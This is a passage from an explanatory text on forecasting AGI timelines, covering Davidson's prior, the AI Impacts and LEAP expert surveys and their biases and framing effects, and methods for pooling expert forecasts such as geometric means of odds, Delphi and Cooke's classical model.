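To find the first-trial probability for these smaller trials, he assumed that the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. At that rate there are about four trials a year, so 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, or about ten trials a year, which gives roughly 670 failures by 2020 and another 170 trials by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 170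 / (1,270 + 670 + 170), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. If the yearly first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of 1/300, the chance is 13%.

He also counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. This required converting between research and computing power. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

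The forecast then depends on future spending. As of September 2020, the largest training run was for the language model GPT-3 and cost about $4.6 million. If the largest run by 2036 costs $100 million, a yearly p of 1/300 gives a 7% chance of AGI by then, and a p of 1/100 gives 11%. If it costs $100 billion, the chances are 13% and 20%. Davidson raised his central figure for this version to 15% after including estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, mostly because those estimates suggest a later start date.

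| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine these versions, Davidson initially gave 30% of the weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of versions that made AGI by 2020 likely. For example, if a forecaster gives equal weight to a yearly p of 1/100 and one of 1/1,000, 64 years of failure shift the weights to 39% and 61%.

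His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% for 2036. He chose these inputs to be cautious or aggressive, so the range is not a margin of sampling error. The 1% estimate uses a p of 1/1,000 and puts no weight on computing power. The 18% estimate uses a p of 1/100 and puts 80% weight on a start date of 2000.

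### First trials and visible progress

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and that a constant chance of success is the wrong model of invention. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. The chance of success was practically zero, and became high only once people understood electricity and had suitable materials. Another commenter replied that Edison found a working filament by testing one material after another, much as the model assumes. But he did this near the end of a long history of attempts, so his case supports a constant chance only over short periods. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* similarly points out that technology presumably improves, which should make AGI more likely over time.

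The start date matters little when p is low. With yearly trials and a p of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but only to about 3% if years of faster growth or technological progress count for more. A late start makes a bigger difference when p is high, as the last column of the table shows.

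Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic, and he also tried models in which AGI requires several achievements, one after another. In these models, the chance of success is very low in the early years, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing, since there might be only one. If a forecaster knows that three independent achievements are missing, and that researchers have been working on each since 1956, even Laplace's generous prior gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is only 0.8%.

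So what people know about the remaining distance matters a great deal, but the framework deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what researchers expect. Davidson acknowledges that for some people this is the most important evidence, but replies that the result is a prior to be updated. A person who starts at 5% can ask whether the other evidence justifies a higher or lower figure.

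Part of the update only requires counting the additional failures. In 2021, Davidson noted that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simple example with p = 1/300, if no system meets his definition by the end of 2026, there are 70 failures and ten years left, and the chance falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. Updating the versions based on researchers and computing power also requires replacing the forecasts of growth since 2020 with the actual figures. Faster growth than forecast means more failed trials so far and, if it continues, more trials in the remaining years.

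The forecaster also has to update on the progress since 2021. Bayes' rule does this using the ratio of how likely that progress would be if AGI were to arrive by 2036 to how likely it would be if AGI were not. This ratio can't be estimated from the years of failure. A chance of 4.6% means odds of about 1 to 21. If the progress is five times as likely with AGI arriving by 2036, the odds become 5 to 21 and the chance rises to 19%. If it is twenty times as likely, the chance rises to 49%.

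A forecaster may also count the same evidence twice. Some of the progress came from more researchers and more computing power, which the forecaster may already have counted as extra trials. In that case, the question is how surprising the progress is given those inputs. The prior matters less as the evidence about progress gets better. Davidson gives the example of transistor counts, which people can forecast by extending a steady trend. If someone could measure the remaining distance to AGI in the same way, forecasters would have little reason to start from the years of failure.

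## Surveys and panels of experts

Davidson's prior deliberately leaves out what AI researchers expect, so a forecaster who starts from it may want to update on their opinions. A survey can mislead because the people who answer may not represent the experts, or because the experts themselves may not know. Better sampling helps only with the first problem. For example, even a perfectly representative poll of astronomers in 1500 would have found that nearly all believed the Sun went round the Earth.

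### How AI Impacts draws its sample

Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts invite people to take ESPAI if they published peer-reviewed research at selected venues in the previous year, regardless of reputation. The 2022 survey covered two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. This fixed rule stops organisers from favouring people whose views they share, but it also leaves out anyone who does not publish, including researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

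AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood the questions. About 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part.

AI Impacts gave most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, while each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, received about 250 estimates. AI Impacts also assigned different wordings at random, so a large difference in answers between versions is probably due to the wording rather than the people.

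Each forecast consists of three points on a cumulative curve, for example the years by which HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### The people who did not answer

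Non-response bias arises when people who decline a survey would have answered differently from those who take part. With a 15% response rate, it could in principle be very large. If half the respondents hold some opinion, its share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents hold it, to 92.5%, if they all do. Only evidence about the non-respondents can narrow that range.

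A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected non-response bias. The commenter argued that many AI researchers do not seem very worried about risks from AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known the survey covered such risks until they opened it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The most direct check compares respondents by how much they had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median 5% chance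 of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from advanced AI, the same as all respondents.

This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure by responding in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, because a researcher who thinks HLMI is centuries away may consider a survey on the future of AI progress a waste of time, regardless of what the invitation leaves out. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts considers this unlikely.

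The response rate is ordinary, though that does not rule out bias. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but lower rates for long invitation lists, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. If they make up a share s of the researchers invited, their lower response rate makes the average date too late by 0.16 × s × 11 years, which is less than two years for any s. Differences of this size cannot change the overall results much, but larger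 differences in traits that nobody recorded could.

### The dates since 2016

The table shows when the combined forecast in each round reached a 50% chance of HLMI.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for human-level machine intelligence became only about two years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the forecast as eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports a similar date from a separate survey in late 2019, with a 50% chance by 2060. That survey went to some of the 2016 respondents and to new people, whose views were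 similar to those of the 2016 sample.

The big change came in 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047. The 2060 date is the 2022 survey's result after small corrections to the code. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also recruited from a wider range of venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinions.

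The same researchers' forecasts for concrete tasks changed far less. The 50% date for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Distant dates have more room to move, but the change for HLMI was also large in proportion, cutting the remaining time by about a third. Respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their views about particular abilities. This is a reason to treat the HLMI date as a less firm estimate than the task dates.

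AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round was larger. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

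*Portfolio* adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. This could matter a great deal if these researchers' expectations differ from those of other researchers. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with the American public. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

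The comparison shows how much an answer can depend on who gives it, but not how Anthropic's staff differ from academic researchers or which group is right. Anthropic's staff work with AI systems before the public sees them, which should help them forecast. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and they work with colleagues who agree with them.

### Different wordings, different dates

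Even with a perfect sample, the wording of a question can change the answer. Researchers call this a framing effect. AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents give the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will exist within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

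The answers to both versions are points on the same cumulative probability curve, so they should agree. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2045 should answer "2045" when asked for the year and "50%" when asked for the probability.

In 2023, the 50% date was 2040 (17 years away) for people who named years and 2057 (34 years away) for people who named probabilities. Earlier rounds showed an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore lies between the two groups' answers and would change under a different weighting.

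The difference between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. In 2022, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2060 for HLMI and in 2164 for FAOL. These dates moved to 2047 and 2116 in 2023, and to 2042 and 2098 in 2024. The gap already appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, and a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL.

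Some respondents may have taken FAOL to require adoption, but Grace and colleagues also offer other possible reasons for the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected disruption serious enough to delay the 50% date by about 70 years. People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before the FAOL question, respondents also forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. The occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own kind of work.

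Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, concludes more harshly that respondents did not think the question through. If both dates are right, machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, and it is hard to see why automating some occupation would then take another two generations. The dates come from different, randomly assigned groups, so no individual necessarily believes both. But the groups should have similar beliefs on average, so at least one of the dates is a poor guide to what researchers think.

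Framing can have even larger effects on small probabilities. In research the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

These results suggest that many respondents probably form an opinion when asked, based on a general sense of how fast AI is advancing and shaped partly by the question, rather than report a probability distribution they had already worked out. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", although individual forecasts varied widely. This suggests that many had never compared their dates with their colleagues'.

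Still, the answers contain information. The results for 2016, 2019 and 2022 were close to one another, which random guesses without any shared view would not explain. Changes over time are also more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording hardly changes between rounds and its effect should partly cancel out. In 2023, even the version of the question that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. So researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, though nobody can say whether they expected it in 2040 or 2057.

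A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement among experts. The margin of error around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people took part, not because their opinions had converged.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts treats the results as rough estimates. It defends collecting them because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, and because governments deciding how to treat AI already rely on somebody's guesses.

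### LEAP, a panel that answers repeatedly

ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, so a change in the average answer can come from people changing their minds or from different people taking part. A panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since summer 2025, with new questions every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The Institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

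The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the panel's first round and again in spring 2026. They rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. Surveying a new sample each time would have shown the small rise in the average, but not how many people changed their forecasts in each direction.

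The same round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
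- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the Institute's article gives a different standard, in which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The forecasts apply to the fuller definition.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

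People can easily leave out the condition when they quote "AGI by 2050". Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to several questions may not match any one person's beliefs.

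LEAP's dates are later than ESPAI's 2042, although its AGI is in most respects easier to build than HLMI. LEAP's AGI does no physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and can cost more than a human. But it has to be on sale, and a majority of the panel has to recognise it. ESPAI also asked respondents to assume that science suffers no major disruption. Because the surveys differ in their respondents, definitions and assumptions, LEAP's later dates do not show that experts became more cautious between 2024 and 2026. Differences in how ESPAI framed its questions also changed the answers by more than the gap between the two surveys.

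### Settling questions by what panelists will later agree on

LEAP asks what its members will agree on because people may well disagree about whether a given system is AGI. A later vote gives the Institute a definite outcome to score forecasts against, so forecasters have a reason to answer carefully. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a related method called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. The Institute's researchers also argue that a panel's verdict is more reliable than one member's. A member who will see rapid progress whatever happens can still predict fairly what the others will conclude.

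The cost is that each answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel:

P(panel agrees) = P(panel agrees given AGI) × P(AGI) + P(panel agrees given no AGI) × P(no AGI)

Suppose a panelist gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100 and expects the panel to agree that it exists with a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it does not. The chance that the panel will agree AGI exists is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. This is only slightly below the panelist's 85% for AGI itself, but the gap grows when a forecaster trusts the panel less. Forecasters also have little incentive to be careful about the dates that matter most, because no one will score a forecast for 2050 for decades.

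In 2025 the Institute misreported its results from a question of this type. Panelists in the first round read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

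Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The panelist should then expect an average share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. This is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which the Institute used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be 10%, because the panelist sees an 80% chance of that share. The expected share equals the panelist's probability of rapid progress if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, but not in general.

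Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to probably several different questions, and no later calculation can separate them.

Critics also objected that the scenarios left no room for progress slower than "slow", so a vote for that scenario might mean only that it was the closest match available. One of the report's researchers accepted that the Institute should have mentioned the "best match" condition when presenting the results. The researcher added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while the critic who raised the point thought it very unlikely even by 2030. If people disagree this much about what a description means, or about what AI can already do, a vote in 2030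 may do little to settle which scenario occurred.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. The corrected text states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute's researchers maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which were based on several other questions.

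The AGI question of 2026 avoids the worst of this confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote. One critic proposed going further by asking panelists both how likely they think an event is and what they expect the panel's verdict to be. The Institute could score the forecast of the verdict, and the other answer would show what the panelists believe about the event.

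## Combining many judgements into one distribution

The 2023 ESPAI collected thousands of forecasts that differed widely, but most readers wanted a single date. Producing one requires pooling the forecasts, and different pooling rules can give very different dates.

### Rules for pooling two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to take the mean of the probabilities. Another is to take the median, which is the middle value, or the mean of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even.

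A third rule uses odds, o = p / (1 − p), so a 1% chance means odds of 1/99 and a 10% chance means odds of 1/9. The forecaster takes the geometric mean of the odds (for two numbers, the square root of their product) and converts it back to a probability with p = o / (1 + o). Extremising means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the forecast further from 50%.

| Rule | Formula | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
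|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median | middle value | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), as a probability | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Extremised, with a = 1.5 | (pooled odds)^1.5, as a probability | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Adamczewski uses these pairs to show how little the mean responds to a very low forecast. When the first forecaster goes from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely moves, while the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds. This sensitivity helps if the forecaster has strong evidence but hurts if they are overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the others forecast.

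Whether to average probabilities or log odds depends on why the forecasters differ. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours averaging probabilities when one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust. If exactly one figure is right, and each is equally likely to be, the overall probability is their mean, 5.5%.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger if both forecasters are partly right. It also gives the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after using Bayes' rule to update on the same evidence. If new evidence multiplies both forecasters' odds by five, the geometric mean gives 14% in either order, while the mean of probabilities gives 23% if they pool first and 20% if they update first.

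The geometric mean can depend on how someone divides the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters each give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040. The first gives 80% to a later date and 10% to never, and the second gives 10% to a later date and 80% to never. Pooling all three outcomes with the geometric mean gives a 15% chance by 2040, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 10% however they are divided.

Extremising makes sense when forecasters have separate evidence. If three people start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that raises their forecast to 70%, someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Averaging gives only 70%. If all three found the same clue, 70% is right and extremising would be a mistake.

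On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing how they were combined, and brought all three scores down to between 0.116 and 0.122. Extremising made little difference to the Brier score but gave worse results on a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

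### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's two versions of each question produced different sets of three points on the cumulative curve. The fixed-years version used 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. To pool these answers, analysts first have to turn each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of the points but usually not all three. The researchers therefore chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the probabilities. Adamczewski objects that squared error treats a miss of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%, where it represents a much bigger change in belief. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which multiplies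 the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the pooled result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of pooling rule mattered more. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds, because in nearly every year many people's curves are close to 0% or 100%. Averaging the years also fails, because a few people gave enormous numbers that pulled the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL up to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. He chose the median, which gives the same curve whether he applies it to probabilities or to years. He has very low confidence that it is better than the mean of probabilities, which AI Impacts used.

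He also pooled the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), giving them equal weight. The combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With AI Impacts' method, the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, and the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843.

Adamczewski combines the two survey results because readers tend to pick one. He found seven papers that quoted either result, and six of them gave only the one for HLMI. But respondents gave very different dates for two questions that should have had similar answers, and combining the dates does not explain the difference. He also chose to weight the questions equally, and a reader who trusts one more than the other would get a different date.

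### Curves that hide opposed camps

If 100 people all give an event a 50% chance, the mean is 50%. The mean is also 50% if half of them say 2% and half say 98%, even though nobody thinks the chance is close to 50%. The median can be worse in the split case, because one person switching answers can move it from 50% to 2% or 98%.

Something similar happened with FAOL. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that people's curves gave for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, while the answers about HLMI were less divided. He therefore recommends showing the range of opinion around the pooled curve. For his combined curve, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this range comes from differences in wording rather than in belief.

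LEAP's experts also disagreed about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

Averaging percentiles can create a forecast that every expert would reject. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a quantity is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead puts nearly half the probability on each expert's range.

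*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study in which 48 experts on foodborne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but averaging their probabilities gave a pooled distribution with a median close to 200. Across 49 studies, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the distributions with equal weights.

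### How many independent opinions?

All these rules lose much of their power when forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance v and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the average of n errors is then

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent errors has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the formula from the first section for the number of independent forecasters, or effective sample size:

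m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With the 2,778 respondents of the 2023 ESPAI and a correlation r of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,778 / 278.7, or about ten independent opinions. Only 1,714 of them gave forecasts for HLMI, but using that number barely changes the result, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. If r were 0.01, the full sample would equal about 97 independent opinions, and if r were 0.3, about three.

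Nobody can measure r for HLMI, because that requires comparing many forecasts with outcomes. Disagreement among forecasters does not show that r is low. A shared assumption could make everyone's date 20 years too late without changing how spread out the dates are.

Adding people to the sample therefore helps very little if they resemble those already in it, but can help a lot if their errors have different causes. A second group of the same size, equally accurate but with errors unrelated to those of the first, would double the effective sample size from ten to twenty. It is hard to find people who know as much about AI but have learned it from different sources.

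### The Delphi method

Organisers can let experts respond to one another instead of pooling their answers mathematically. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for this purpose. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the answers, usually without names. The experts can revise their answers, and the facilitator may repeat the process until the answers settle. Keeping the experts apart is meant to stop senior or forceful people from dominating the discussion.

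Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of Delphi to decide what AI forecasters should study. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part. The experts listed important questions and methods, and the facilitators merged duplicates and sent the list back for discussion. In the second round, 12 experts rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The ratings produced a research agenda. Because ratings of importance can't be checked against later outcomes, the exercise provides no evidence about whether Delphi improves forecasts.

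Delphi participants can keep their original answers, and some versions of the method are designed to bring out opposing views. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, therefore overgeneralises when it criticises Delphi for trying to remove uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. Still, agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Feedback can make each expert better informed while also making their errors more alike. If it raised the correlation between their errors, r, from 0.1 to 0.3, the effective size of a 12-person panel would fall from 5.7 to 2.8. Delphi would then improve the pooled forecast only if each expert's own error shrank enough to offset this.

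### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Analysts test the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts do not. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, used the model to forecast how common certain drug-resistant bacteria would be in four European countries up to 2026. They interviewed each expert, asking ten seed questions based on surveillance data as well as the forecasting questions.

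The standard version has five steps:

1. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
2. The analysts count how many true answers to the seed questions fall in each bin. They calculate 2N × Σ s ln(s / p), where N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in a bin and p is the expected share. A chi-squared test turns this into a calibration score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly.
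3. They calculate an information score, which is higher for experts with narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score.
5. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the remaining questions.

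For example, suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions. The calibration score is a perfect 1 if one true value falls below the expert's 5th percentile, one falls above the 95th and nine fall in each of the two middle bins. The score is about 0.10 if three fall below, three above and seven in each middle bin, and about 0.0001 if five fall in each of the four bins.

Since calibration scores vary much more than information scores, a few people can get nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of nine participants received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, so seniority would have been a poor basis for the weights.

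In early tests, the weights from Cooke's method scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers had judged the method by its own scoring formula and on the same seed questions that set the weights.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review tests that left out one question at a time. In the first, Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later test of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that such tests are biased against the method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that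 question.

Cooke and colleagues instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, and repeated this for every possible choice of that 80%. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while their average calibration was slightly worse (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). The comparison still uses the method's own scoring formula, and Cooke is an author of both reviews. It also tests the weights only on seed questions, because the outcomes that analysts actually want to forecast are rarely available.

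About three-quarters of the 530 experts in those studies failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. But the test assumes that the seed questions are independent. If the questions all depend on one trend, a single surprise can make an expert wrong about most of them. Simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) showed that this dependence could make the standard test fail up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

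### Seed questions for distant AI outcomes

To use Cooke's method for HLMI, analysts would need seed questions that they can settle soon but that are still relevant to an event perhaps decades away. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten of these questions. Experts need time to answer each one, and a 15-minute survey like ESPAI has little to spare. Cooke and colleagues distinguish sharply between such surveys and structured expert judgement, and advise against using mailed questionnaires to measure uncertainty.

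In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) included four short-term test questions in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked, for example, how likely highly automated cars were to be available by the end of 2019 and how likely an OpenAI system was to beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Four yes-or-no questions are too few to reveal any but very large differences in forecasting skill.

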